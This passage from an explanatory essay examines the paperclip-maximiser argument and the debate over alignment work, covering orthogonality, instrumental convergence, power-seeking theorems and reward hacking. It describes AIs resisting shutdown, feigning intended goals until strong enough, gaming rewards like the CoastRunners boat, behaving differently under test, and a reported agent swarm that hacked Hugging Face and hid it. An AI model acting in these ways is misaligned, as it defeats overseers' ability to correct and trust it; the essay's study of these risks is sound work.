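# Is value alignment work needed? The paperclip-maximiser argument and the public failures of current AI systems

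## What is in dispute

The paperclip maximiser is an imagined AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Philosophers and AI researchers use it to show how a harmless-looking goal could lead to catastrophe, and many of them conclude that designers must get a powerful system's goals right before switching it on. This work is called alignment. People disagree about whether it is needed and how soon, partly because the AI systems most of them have encountered are chatbots that make silly mistakes and seem nothing like the paperclip maximiser.

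The philosopher Nick Bostrom told an early version of the story in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). A well-meaning team builds a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, and mistakenly designs it with making paperclips as its top goal. The system resists every attempt to change that goal, because a different goal would mean fewer paperclips. Without any malice, it turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

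Newspapers still use the paperclip story. A September 2026 article in the Hindustan Times, *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*, used it to explain why some people inside AI companies fear for human survival. One of them, Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic, put the risk of extinction over the next decade at more than 10%. The critics in the article mostly question the companies' motives, suspecting them of marketing or of wanting rules that would hobble smaller rivals. Those suspicions may be correct, but they don't address the paperclip argument itself, as the objection from clumsiness does.

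### The two positions

The sceptical position, for short the clumsiness argument, begins with what people see when they use AI. In its strongest form it runs:

1. The AI systems now in use blunder. They state falsehoods with confidence, lose track of long tasks and stop at obstacles that a competent person would get round.
2. A system that blunders in these ways does not pursue any goal efficiently, good or bad.
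3. The paperclip catastrophe needs an efficient pursuer, able to carry out long plans and to defeat the people who try to stop it.
4. Today's systems are the best evidence about tomorrow's, since developers build both by much the same methods.
5. So people who worry about a powerful system with a wrong goal overstate the danger, and their effort would do more good elsewhere.

Premise 1 has plenty of support. Over 100 independent experts wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* from evidence published before December 2025. It lists fabricated legal citations and medical misdiagnoses among the harms that AI errors had already caused. It also cites a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions, and reports that systems that act on their own reliably fail at longer tasks.

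The argument depends most on premise 4. Without it, the other premises show only that no present system is a paperclip maximiser, which few people on the other side deny. A sceptic might defend premise 4 by predicting that AI systems will stay clumsy, and some experts do think they will never develop the abilities a catastrophe would need. Or the sceptic might say the clumsiness shows that a language model is a bundle of habits picked up from text, with no single goal that could be the wrong one. This second defence is harder to answer because it could still hold if AI systems became much more skilled.

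The opposing position, the growth argument, runs:

1. The capability of AI systems is growing, and tasks that defeat one generation are often easy for a later one.
2. The harm that a system can do by pursuing a wrong goal grows with its capability.
3. Growth in capability does not by itself put a wrong goal right.
4. Learning to set goals reliably takes time, and designers may be unable to correct a system that is already capable enough to resist them.
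5. So the blunders of present systems do not lower the need for alignment work.

For premise 1, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that the length of tasks AI systems can complete on their own had doubled about every seven months since 2019. For premise 2, Gabriel (2020) points out in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that designers can rarely write down everything they care about. A system therefore optimises a stand-in for the real objective, and even if the stand-in is almost right, the outcome that scores best on it could be disastrous. Premise 3 rests on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom (2012) defends it in *The Superintelligent Will*. The part of premise 4 about resistance draws on instrumental convergence, the claim that the same means, such as staying switched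 on and gaining resources, are useful for very different final goals.

The growth argument removes only one reason to worry less about alignment. Someone could accept it and still think that the need for alignment work was small to begin with, because wrong goals are unlikely or easy to fix. A positive case for the work has to come from the paperclip argument itself or from evidence that real systems do pick up wrong goals.

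People on both sides can agree that current AI systems make mistakes, and that a system that efficiently pursued a wrong goal would be dangerous. They disagree about what today's mistakes are evidence of. Even the point of agreement needs some care after the summer of 2026, when, according to the Hindustan Times, a swarm of OpenAI's systems hacked into the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to hide what it had done.

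Shen, Jin and colleagues (2023) write in *Large Language Model Alignment* that for decades AI fell so far short of human performance that people mocked it as "artificial idiot". Almost nobody worked on alignment then, they say, because getting AI to work at all seemed more urgent. A sceptic can say that those researchers lost nothing by waiting, while the other side can reply that the mockery became outdated quite suddenly.

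### Terms

Shen and colleagues report that researchers in the field treat "alignment" and "value alignment" as interchangeable and have no agreed definition of either, but the difference between the two matters for this dispute.

In the narrow sense, an AI system is aligned if it tries to do what its designers want. The researcher Paul Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, gives a close variant in which an operator, H, replaces the designers. His example is a human assistant who goes out to buy apples for H, believing that H likes them, when H prefers oranges. On Christiano's definition the assistant is still aligned, because the assistant is trying to do what H wants. Knowing H better would make the assistant more useful without making them more aligned. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano gave an example of a misaligned system, an AI that wants there to be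 a lot of paperclips in the long run while humanity wants to flourish.

Christiano concedes that the definition is very imprecise, since nobody knows quite how to apply a word like "motive" to a machine. He adds that alignment is hard to talk about at very low levels of capability, because asking whether an assistant is aligned with H may be meaningless if the assistant cannot recognise H. This bears on the clumsiness argument, since the blunders of a sufficiently weak system are not evidence that its goals are either safe or dangerous. Shen and colleagues object that the definition is too general, because almost all AI models are trying to do what their creators want. But a large part of the dispute is about whether a trained model has learned its creators' purpose or something that merely resembled it in training.

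Value alignment also requires the system's goals to fit human values, which following instructions does not guarantee. Gabriel separates six possible targets for alignment: instructions, expressed intentions, preferences revealed by behaviour, the preferences a rational and informed person would have, a person's real interests, and moral values. A system that obeys instructions literally can give people what they asked for but not what they wanted, as happened to King Midas when he asked for everything he touched to turn to gold. Following the user's intent avoids that problem, but the user may be misinformed or may want to hurt somebody. A system that helps its user poison someone is aligned with that user but not with most other people. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) notes that the usual training on human feedback treats every judgement alike, whether it reflects a deep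 moral commitment or a passing taste.

The paperclip maximiser already fails the narrower test of doing what its designers intended, so the story most directly supports work on making systems follow intent. How far alignment work should go beyond that depends on other problems, such as misuse and disagreement about values, which would remain even if every system did exactly what its operator meant.

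An agent, in current usage, is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over a series of steps, with little human direction between them. A system that reads the inbox, answers the messages and books the meeting room is an agent, while a chatbot that only drafts an email is not. The distinction matters because a person usually reads a chatbot's answer before anything happens, whereas an agent's mistake can do damage before anybody looks.

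Two kinds of bad result can look the same from outside:

- A **capability failure** comes from a lack of skill, although the system was trying to do the right thing. Somebody asks a chatbot to add up the cost of a holiday, and it gets the sum wrong.
- An **alignment failure** comes from pursuing something other than what the designers wanted, although the system could have done better. Somebody shows a chatbot a weak job application, and it calls the letter excellent because praise earned good ratings in training, though it could have listed the faults.

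Telling them apart takes evidence about what the system could have done, which a screenshot seldom provides.

Reward hacking is scoring well on the measure a system is trained or tested on while defeating the purpose of the task. Gabriel cites a system that learned to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners by driving in circles to collect points, never finishing the race. Goal misgeneralisation is competent pursuit, in new conditions, of a goal that matched the intended one only in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a game-playing system to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the system ignored it and went to the old place. The boat's designers had chosen a poor measure, whereas the coin system's training could not distinguish "get the coin" from "go to that place"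 because the coin never moved.

### How a language model gets its training

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and most current agents, starts as a large network of numerical weights with no skill. Developers first pre-train it on an immense body of text. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, word fragment), and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next word more probable. After billions or trillions of examples, the model can imitate most kinds of writing. Developers then train it on human feedback. People judge the model's answers, and reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens rewarded behaviour, shifts the weights towards answers that people prefer. Developers also apply reinforcement learning to tasks that can be checked, such as mathematics and programming, rewarding correct answers and working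 code. They typically alternate between these later methods and tests until they are satisfied with the results.

Later disputes are about which stage of training shapes a model's goals. Training by imitation rewards no outcome in the world, so a model trained only this way might have no goal of its own and reproduce the aims of whoever it imitates. Training on human feedback rewards answers that people approve of. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions an experiment in which such feedback made systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. Training on checkable tasks rewards passing the check by any means, which comes closest to the single-minded pressure in the paperclip story.

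It is unclear how closely current AI systems resemble the paperclip maximiser. Gabriel describes reinforcement learning systems in general as "very powerful optimisers" and considers that tendency central to some long-term safety concerns. Christiano warns against inferring a system's motives from the objective that shaped it, because evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, yet humans do not generally try to maximise it. If he is right, the training method alone cannot establish that a model will be a maximiser or that it will want what its trainers rewarded, and this uncertainty is a problem for optimists too.

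### Three questions, and the evidence for each

Participants often run together three questions that have separate answers.

**Is the paperclip argument sound?** The argument is about a hypothetical system, so the blunders of an actual chatbot cannot refute it. To refute it, a critic has to show that a premise is false or that a step in the reasoning is faulty.

One dispute is whether present AI systems fit the paperclip-maximiser argument. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three conditions for AI systems to escape human control: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. Clumsiness is relevant to the first condition, but a system could be well or badly disposed however skilful it is.

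**Should alignment work start now?** The answer depends on how likely people are to build powerful systems with wrong goals, how bad the result would be, how long alignment work takes, and whether work on today's models will help with later ones. The same publication describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which early measures may prove useless or harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. Research is a smaller commitment than regulation, so the risk of acting too early is a weaker objection to it.

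The debate tends to overlook some combinations of answers. Somebody might find the paperclip argument sound and still call the work premature, because nobody knows what the dangerous systems will look like inside. Somebody else might think that present systems fit the story badly and still want the work done. In a 2014 interview quoted by Shen and colleagues, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said that, for practical reasons, even "relatively unintelligent" systems operating among people would need value alignment. The clumsiness argument is that work need not start now because present systems do not fit the story, but that conclusion requires a further premise about how much warning there will be.

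Each kind of evidence can do some of these jobs and not others:

| Evidence | Soundness of the argument | Fit of present systems | Starting work now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theory | Can expose a hidden premise or a bad inference | Can specify what to look for, but cannot find it | Can show what is at stake, but gives no date |
| Case reports | Can illustrate a step, or supply a counterexample to a sweeping claim | Show that a behaviour occurs in real use, seldom how often or why | Show harms that already need attention |
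| Experiments | Can test a premise, such as whether training can instil a wrong goal | Can separate lack of skill from a wrong goal, in artificial conditions | Can show whether today's alignment methods work |
| Trends | Can test whether wrong goals fade as capability grows | Show whether the fit is getting closer | Bear on how much time is left, if the trend holds |
| Surveys | Record who finds the argument convincing | Add little to direct tests | Supply rough probabilities where nothing firmer exists |

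Case reports need particular caution because they reach the public selectively. People share a chatbot's absurd answer because it is funny, while long runs of correct answers and unnoticed misbehaviour go unreported. A collection of public blunders can therefore exaggerate how incompetent these systems are and also miss the failures that matter most to the paperclip argument. Experiments have a related weakness. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models now regularly identify test prompts as tests, and may behave differently when they do. The same report found that expert opinion on loss of control ranges from calling it "implausible" to believing it could lead to human extinction, so a survey average may describe nobody's view.

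## The paperclip-maximiser argument, premise by premise

### Two versions of the story

In his 2003 paper, Bostrom first uses paperclips as an example of a completely arbitrary goal, where he warns readers not to expect human motives in a machine. He returns to them later in the story of the misdesigned superintelligence. He wanted designers to give the first superintelligence a friendly top goal, and he thought it would then stay friendly for the same reason that the paperclip maximiser keeps its goal. He concluded that people should build a superintelligence with great care but as soon as possible, because it could help against other dangers, such as weapons made with advanced nanotechnology.

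In a mailing-list post in March 2003, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky mentioned a machine devoted to making paperclips. Bostrom presented his paper a few months later, though the dates do not settle who thought of the story first. In October 2022 Yudkowsky complained on Twitter that people wrongly retell the story as one about an AI whose makers order it to produce paperclips and get what they ordered. This puzzled a reader on the forum LessWrong, who asked in *What's wrong with the paperclips scenario?* why nearly every introduction to the subject told it that way.

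LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* gives the lesson Yudkowsky says he intended. The makers try to give the AI some other goal, but its internal processes settle on one that looks completely arbitrary to a human, and tiny molecular squiggles shaped like paperclips happen to satisfy it. People in the field call it an outer alignment failure when designers specify the wrong goal; the boat that circled for points is a small example. They call it an inner alignment failure when designers specify a good goal but the system learns something else, as happened on a small scale with the system that ran to where the coin used to be.

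The difference matters because a common reply to the story is that nobody would tell a powerful machine to maximise paperclips. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion agreed, and worried that readers who rightly dismiss the scenario will also dismiss the risk. The reply partly works against Bostrom's version, although he could substitute a goal somebody might really choose, such as human happiness. It doesn't apply to Yudkowsky's version, because nobody in that version chooses paperclips as the goal.

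In *Paperclip maximizer*, Yudkowsky defines a paperclip maximiser's utility as the number of paperclips multiplied by the seconds that each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. If paperclip *i* lasts *tᵢ* seconds, the utility is *t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + …*, and the agent takes whichever action it expects to make this sum largest. It need not reason perfectly, but whenever it has weighed two actions, it always prefers the one it expects to yield more paperclips. The argument depends heavily on this consistency, which people with goals seldom show.

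### The AI that never stops counting

Asking for a fixed number of paperclips might not solve the problem. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues that even an AI told to make exactly one million might never stop, because it can never be quite certain that it has succeeded.

Suppose a system's utility is 1 if there are exactly a million paperclips and 0 otherwise. After a careful count it is 99.9999% sure that there are a million, so stopping has an expected utility of 0.999999. Another count would raise this to 0.9999999, a gain of 0.0000009. The gain is tiny, but if the system values nothing else, nothing outweighs it. So the system counts again, and eventually turns the solar system into equipment for counting better. Bostrom made the same point in 2012 about a goal of only 32 paperclips, with the condition that no other action has a higher expected utility.

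The argument is weakest at that condition. If the system places even a slight value on something that endless counting would use up, it will stop once another check is worth less to it than what the check would use. A deadline also helps, since an AI that has to have the paperclips ready by six o'clock gains nothing by counting them at seven, though it might still do something drastic before six.

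The philosopher John Danaher discusses two other repairs in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Designers could accept any number of paperclips from 800,000 to 1.5 million, or they could let the AI stop once it was 95% sure it had met its goal. Bostrom answers that the AI could never be certain of having landed in the range, and that nothing guarantees it would reach 95% by a method people would find sensible. Danaher admits that he doesn't know what to make of this. Bostrom's answer about the 95% threshold looks weak, because the easiest way to be 95% sure of having made some paperclips is to make them and look. But the repair works only if designers can install a threshold, and the argument is largely about whether they can install what they intend.

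### The premises

Without the paperclips, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Unless designers learn how to prevent it, a superintelligence will probably have a final goal that they did not want.
2. For most such goals, it would do best by staying on, keeping its goal and taking resources that people need.
3. It would be powerful enough to do this against human opposition.
4. So a superintelligence that people build before they have learnt to set its goals will probably bring catastrophe.

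The orthogonality thesis supports only part of the premise about goals. It is about which minds are possible, and a benevolent superintelligence is as possible as one that makes paperclips. Bostrom notes in a footnote that the thesis does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence a chosen goal. To get from "could have a bad goal" to "probably will", the argument needs a further claim about how people build these systems and what goals the systems usually end up with.

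According to AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025), an essay by outside contributors, the classic arguments fill this gap by treating an AI's goal as a random draw from all possible goals, few of which are compatible with human survival. Nobody builds AI by drawing goals at random, so a defender of these arguments has to explain why the result would be about as bad as if they did. Bostrom's explanation is that a simple goal, such as calculating digits of pi, is probably easier to give a machine than human values are. That was plausible when researchers expected to write a system's goal in code, because a programmer can define pi in a few lines but not human welfare. It is less plausible for a system that learns from billions of pages written by and about people.

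### Can any goal go with any intelligence?

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allows a few exceptions to his thesis. A very simple mind could not hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to become unintelligent might not stay intelligent for long.

A philosopher might object that a superintelligence would discover moral truths and that these would move it to act well. David Hume held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, a system could learn every moral truth without being moved to act on any of them. Bostrom does not rely on Hume. He argues that a system might have other desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or that it might plan superbly but lack whatever faculty people use to grasp moral facts. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who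 cares about his future suffering except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit considered this irrational, but the man could still be extremely good at getting what he wants.

If intelligence means only this kind of skill, the thesis itself is hard to deny. Critics make a stronger case when they question that definition or how likely bad goals are.

Many objections to the argument start from stories in which an AI obeys its instructions in an absurd way. In one of Bostrom's stories, retold in Danaher's essay for the IEET, programmers ask an AI to make people smile, and it paralyses their faces into a permanent grin. When they forbid it to interfere with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. Objectors reply that a superintelligence would surely know that nobody meant this.

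Loosemore, in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), calls this class of scenarios logically incoherent. The title refers to an AI meant to make people happy that puts them on a drug drip while they protest. Such a machine would have overwhelming evidence that people did not mean this by happiness, but would disregard it because of a line in its program. Loosemore argues that a machine that disregards evidence this way would make similar blunders everywhere and never become superintelligent. In a version of the essay for the IEET, he accuses his opponents of hijacking the definition of "intelligence".

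Steven Pinker, in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), finds it odd that a machine could be smart enough to rewire brains and still misunderstand basic things. He thinks intelligence includes the ability to balance conflicting aims. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made a similar argument in the New York Times in 2019. She doubts that anyone can separate intelligence from common sense and values and then attach it to an arbitrary goal.

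Rob Bensinger had answered an earlier form of Loosemore's argument in *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care* (2013). He agrees that a superintelligence would understand what its makers meant, but argues that understanding a wish does not mean sharing it. People who know what sex evolved for, for example, still use contraception. He adds that the makers have to set the goal while the system is still too simple to understand them, and that by the time it does understand, it has no reason to exchange its goal for theirs.

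Bensinger is right that we cannot infer that a system has good goals from the fact that it understands people well. But the critics have narrowed the problem, because the catastrophe can no longer depend on the system misunderstanding what people want. If a system understands what people mean, designers do not have to write down every value and can try to make "do what we meant" its goal. Bostrom suggested in 2003 that people could use the superintelligence itself to work out the real intention behind a request. Designers would still have to get the system to actually have the goal of doing what people meant.

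The point about timing is out of date, because language models understand ordinary requests long before anyone would call them superintelligent, and developers shape their conduct after that. Some people go further and say that current models not only understand what their users mean but mostly do it. The standard reply, also from Bostrom, is that a system with some other goal would have a reason to behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending. Danaher warns that this reply creates a serious problem. If good behaviour may always be a pretence, no amount of it counts as evidence of good goals, and some other kind of evidence is needed.

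Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022) that the argument relies on two notions of intelligence. Defenders make it believable that an AI could get beyond human control by crediting it with general intelligence of the human kind, which includes the ability to reflect on one's aims. When they claim that intelligence can go with any goal, they mean only instrumental intelligence, the skill of reaching a given goal. The argument is invalid if "intelligence" changes its meaning between premises, and if it doesn't, Müller and Cannon think that at least one premise is false. They grant that a merely instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

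The mathematician Olle Häggström defends the argument in a 2021 reply to an early version of their paper. He argues that a paperclip maximiser could read all of moral philosophy and consider whether to keep making paperclips, but it would need a standard for deciding, and its only standard is the number of paperclips.

Häggström has the stronger argument here if the system has one clear goal by which it judges everything else. People do not seem to have such a goal. Bostrom himself remarked in 2003 that humans, with their competing drives and ideals, may have no top goal. Reflection also sometimes changes what people value. Definitions of intelligence cannot settle whether a trained AI system is more like a person or the paperclip maximiser in this respect.

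### Goals learned from people

AI Frontiers grants that intelligence could in principle develop without human-like goals, and argues that a language model, which learns mainly by imitation, is likely to end up with goals roughly like those of the people it imitates. The essay adds that language models became excellent at reasoning without turning into maximisers of any kind, and that one can hardly imagine such a model neurotically recounting a pile of paperclips. (Later researchers have tried to measure this directly.)

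Bostrom had allowed for something similar in 2012. He thought that a digital mind copied from a human brain might inherit that person's motives, though copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. A language model is a much looser copy, trained on what people write.

The essay includes a caveat about reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which resembles the training of AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games with strategies that sometimes baffled human players. A model trained this way no longer only imitates, and its goals may drift away from human ones. Developers now use such training routinely, so the caveat weakens much of the essay's reassurance. The essay also notes that people with ordinary human goals fight wars over scarce resources, and it proposes legal institutions as well as technical work for protection.

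Even if a system's goals are roughly human, we still need to know how close is close enough. Yudkowsky thinks that nearly right is not good enough. In a passage that Danaher quotes, he says that dialling nine of the ten digits of his phone number does not connect you to somebody who is 90% similar to him. An alien species that had human values but was much less prone to boredom might spend its resources replaying one perfect experience over and over.

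Grace (2022), who takes the risk seriously, gives the most extensive critique of this part of the argument in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. She replies that somebody writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom, as a child drawing a face might leave out the nose, but a program that has learned from many photographs of faces does not make that mistake. She calls the distance between the AI's values and human values *d*. It need not be zero, because people's values also differ from one another, and a future shaped by somebody else's values is not usually considered a catastrophe. More training data should make *d* smaller.

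Grace sees one serious threat to this hopeful picture. Training might accidentally produce a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the intended goal. Its real goal could then be almost anything, and *d* would have no limit.

How small *d* has to be also depends on the role the goal plays in the system. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues against building systems that maximally pursue long-term outcomes of their own, since even a small flaw in their motives may be disastrous. People can instead aim for systems that follow instructions in safe ways, where more error is tolerable. This seems right, provided that training can produce an instruction-follower and reliably avoids producing a maximiser.

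### Means that suit most goals

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made a separate case for the premise about means. He argued that even a robot built only to play chess would be dangerous without careful design. It would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, because doing so would help it win more games. His list of drives also includes self-improvement and protecting goals from change. By "drives" he meant tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

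Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People with all sorts of goals fill in tax returns to stay out of trouble, for example, without feeling any urge to do so. He lists five things that are useful for pursuing many different goals: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. An agent with almost any goal that lies in the future has a reason to survive so that it can pursue that goal, even if it places no value on its own existence.

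Bostrom qualifies most of the list. An agent might change its own goal to win the trust of others who can inspect it. It might not want more intelligence if thinking uses more resources than it gains. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, which digests part of its own brain once it has found a rock to live on. An agent may do best not to gather resources if they are hard to obtain or if it has equally powerful rivals. He applies the unlimited expansion of the paperclip story only to a superintelligence that faces no serious opposition. So a weak system could fail to show any of these tendencies even if the premise is true.

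Alexander Turner and colleagues turned part of this reasoning into mathematics in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They studied an idealised agent that moves between states, collects a reward that depends on its current state, and follows the best possible plan for that reward. They compared how many reward functions favour each choice. They proved that in many environments where somebody can shut the agent down, most reward functions make it best to keep options open, and therefore to stay on.

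Suppose an agent can either switch off, which leads to one end state, O, or stay on and choose between three others, A, B and C. If we draw the value of each end state independently from the same continuous distribution, each of the four has a 1/4 probability of being the best. Switching off is best only when O has the highest value, so staying on is best with probability 3/4. If staying on gives access to *n* end states, this probability is *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 99% for 99 end states.

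The proof by Turner and colleagues does not need independent draws. Any four different values can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways, and O gets the highest value in six of them. So for every goal that favours switching off, three rearrangements of the same values favour staying on. This calculation does not assume a fear of death or a wish for power.

Small changes to the case show how much it depends on its assumptions. Suppose first that the agent can stay on but cannot steer, so that it lands in A, B or C by chance. If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then in exactly half of cases staying on has a higher expected value than switching off. Staying on loses its advantage because that advantage came entirely from the agent's ability to reach the state it prefers. This supports the clumsiness argument, but only while the agent remains clumsy.

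Alternatively, suppose the agent can steer, but resisting the off switch subtracts *c* from the value of staying on. With the same evenly spread values, the probability that staying on is best falls to 3/4 − *c* + *c*⁴/4. If *c* is a quarter of the whole range of values, that probability is about 50%.

How training selects an agent's goals matters most. If training reliably makes an agent value switching off whenever a person asks, the number of other goals that would have favoured staying on is irrelevant.

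### How much the theorem shows

J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test Bostrom's list in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He asked what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were random. He found that it would tend to favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, and give it more choices later. He found no bias towards the other means on the list, and concluded that these results at best weakly support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

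One of Gallow's examples is an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Improving its mind or hoarding resources on the way would only delay the milk. A defender of the argument could reply that once the milk has arrived, the agent could spend forever checking that it really is milk, like the AI that counts its paperclips. Asking for milk within ten minutes would avoid that.

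David Thorstad raises five challenges to results of this kind in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024). His main concern is that the theorems do not establish the conclusion people draw from them. An agent may do better by keeping its options open without having any reason to gather so much power that humanity permanently loses control of its future. A theorem about whether an agent prefers staying on to switching off does not show that the agent would seek that much power.

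Turner, now one of the critics, has said that he sometimes fantasises about retracting the 2021 paper because people cite it as evidence about real AI systems. Its theorem applies to agents that follow the best possible plan for a reward, and he doubts that training produces such agents. Elsewhere he argues, as Christiano does, that a trained system does not necessarily pursue what its trainers rewarded. He prefers a later paper that does not assume optimal agents, but complains that people overstate that one too.

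These criticisms weaken the premise but do not refute it. An agent that competently pursues a long-term goal and cares about little else usually has some reason to avoid shutdown and gain resources. The strength of that reason depends on the goal, the drawbacks of acting on it and the agent's other concerns, so the premise alone no longer establishes that the agent would probably do these things.

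The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Stuart Russell argued about the same premise on Facebook in 2019. LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, had written an article with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, saying that people wrongly expect machines to want dominance because humans evolved to want it. Russell replied with the example of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. If a person might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables that person, then the best plan for fetching coffee includes pressing the button. The robot needs no survival instinct for this, since it cannot fetch coffee when it is off.

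LeCun did not dispute the calculation. He answered that one would have to be unbelievably stupid to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and that engineers would add terms to the objective to rule out such behaviour. He also said that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks some years before. Russell took this as support for his own position, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people and changed it only after finding out that it was wrong.

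Russell and LeCun disagree less about instrumental convergence than about engineering. Russell does not think resistance to shutdown is inevitable, and he and his collaborators have shown how to reduce it in theory. If a machine is uncertain what its user wants and believes the user knows better, it can treat an attempt to switch it off as useful information and allow it. LeCun expects people to find such safeguards in the ordinary course of development. But the paperclip argument is about a mistake that resists correction, unlike Facebook's, which the company could correct.

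### The gaps that remain

The premise about power has had less attention than the other two. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence confined to a computer and able to communicate only in text might still persuade its handlers to release it. Grace doubts that being smarter than a person gives anyone much power. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to fetch water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the oceans, thanks to knowledge and institutions that many people built up over time. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with a scientist as brilliant as John von Neumann among them.

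Her comparison works best for a single machine only somewhat cleverer than a person. Software is easy to copy, as Bostrom pointed out, so the right comparison may be with a society of such machines. Another argument, made on LessWrong, is that if AI already ran most of the economy, a system of fairly ordinary ability might take over through some narrow trick. Grace accepts that enough AI labour could overpower humanity, but she regards it as an empirical question how much there would be and how much of it would go to the systems' own goals rather than the tasks people gave them.

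Grace also runs the argument with "corporation" in place of "AI". Corporations pursue goals that do not match human welfare, they seek resources, and they can do far more than any individual, yet few people expect them to end humanity. One could answer that the people inside corporations restrain them, or that corporations are not integrated enough to count as intellects, as Bostrom held. Grace replies that the original argument should then mention these conditions. More careful reasoning can repair this kind of gap, as well as the vagueness she criticises in words like "control" and "power".

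Reasoning is not enough to settle her doubt about whether trained systems will be goal-directed in the dangerous sense. She describes a range that starts with a thermostat. A better thermostat might also operate the windows, and one much further along the range would buy research and build a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees. A useful system could stay near the thermostat end. A robot with a very large set of reflexes ("if the body is in the hallway, move north") might tidy a house reliably without ever looking for new ways to tidy it.

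One argument for expecting systems to move along this range is that an agent with inconsistent preferences has a reason to make them consistent, which would make it more like a maximiser. Grace agrees that there is some pressure to do this, but an agent that changes its own preferences could also replace one inconsistency with another. Commercial pressure may push the other way. If maximisers are hard to control, buyers may prefer milder systems, as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways.

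For several of her gaps, Grace describes what the world would look like if the doubt were justified, which gives researchers something to check:

| The doubt | What people would see if it were justified | What researchers would have to find out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Useful systems may not be maximisers | Systems that make plans for a shop but rarely do anything shocking | Whether trained systems seek out new routes to a goal, and whether they become more consistent |
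| Learned goals may be close enough to human ones | People mostly get what they trained for | How far a system's goals depart from the intended ones, including when it believes nobody is checking |
| Goals may be short-term | Clever agents with no interest in long schemes | Whether training on short tasks ever produces long-term aims |
| Drastic means may not be worth their cost | Systems that chase market share within broad legality | What capable agents do when a rule stands between them and their goal |

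The entries in the last column are facts about what training produces, and nobody can deduce them from the definition of a maximiser. The AI Frontiers essay offers some evidence on these points from language models, but it dates from 2025, before agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face. In 2022, Grace guessed that training at the time produced something closer to the reflex robot than to a maximiser, but she added that existing systems were not the concern. She concluded that existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern, but she did not see how anyone could consider it overwhelmingly likely.

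## What a present failure can show about a future system

Grace's doubts raise questions about what training produces, and researchers can look for answers only in the systems that exist now. A current failure is evidence about later systems only if its cause is likely to persist as systems become more capable. The philosopher Leonard Dung (2023), in *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, argues that some failures meet this condition. He thinks that AI systems already pursue goals their designers did not want, and that designers are likely to find this harder to prevent as the systems improve.

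### The chess program and the boat

Dung counts a machine as having a goal if crediting it with that goal helps people predict, understand or control what it does. For example, someone playing against a chess program might say that it is after the queen. This definition lets Dung discuss wrong goals without settling whether machines have motives in the way people do.

Suppose a simple chess program loses even to mediocre opponents. Its designer wanted it to win, and its moves make sense as attempts to win, so Dung calls it aligned but weak.

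His contrasting case is the boat in CoastRunners. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a system trained on the game's score, which comes from hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. Instead, the system found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet on average it scored 20% more than human players.

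DeepMind (2020) describes this as a fault in "reward shaping", which means rewarding a system on the way to a goal so that it learns faster. The points for targets changed the best strategy from racing to circling. More skill would only have made the boat better at circling, whereas it would have brought the chess program closer to what its designer wanted.

### Three signs of an alignment failure

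Few failures are as clear as the boat's. Dung gives three reasons for blaming a system's goals and not a lack of skill:

1. The right behaviour was no harder than what the system did. People find it easier to steer round the course than to discover and time the loop in the lagoon.
2. Less capable systems sometimes behave better. A clumsier agent might never have found the lagoon, and might have raced as intended. Similarly, a large language model might pick up a subtle racist pattern in its training text that a smaller one misses.
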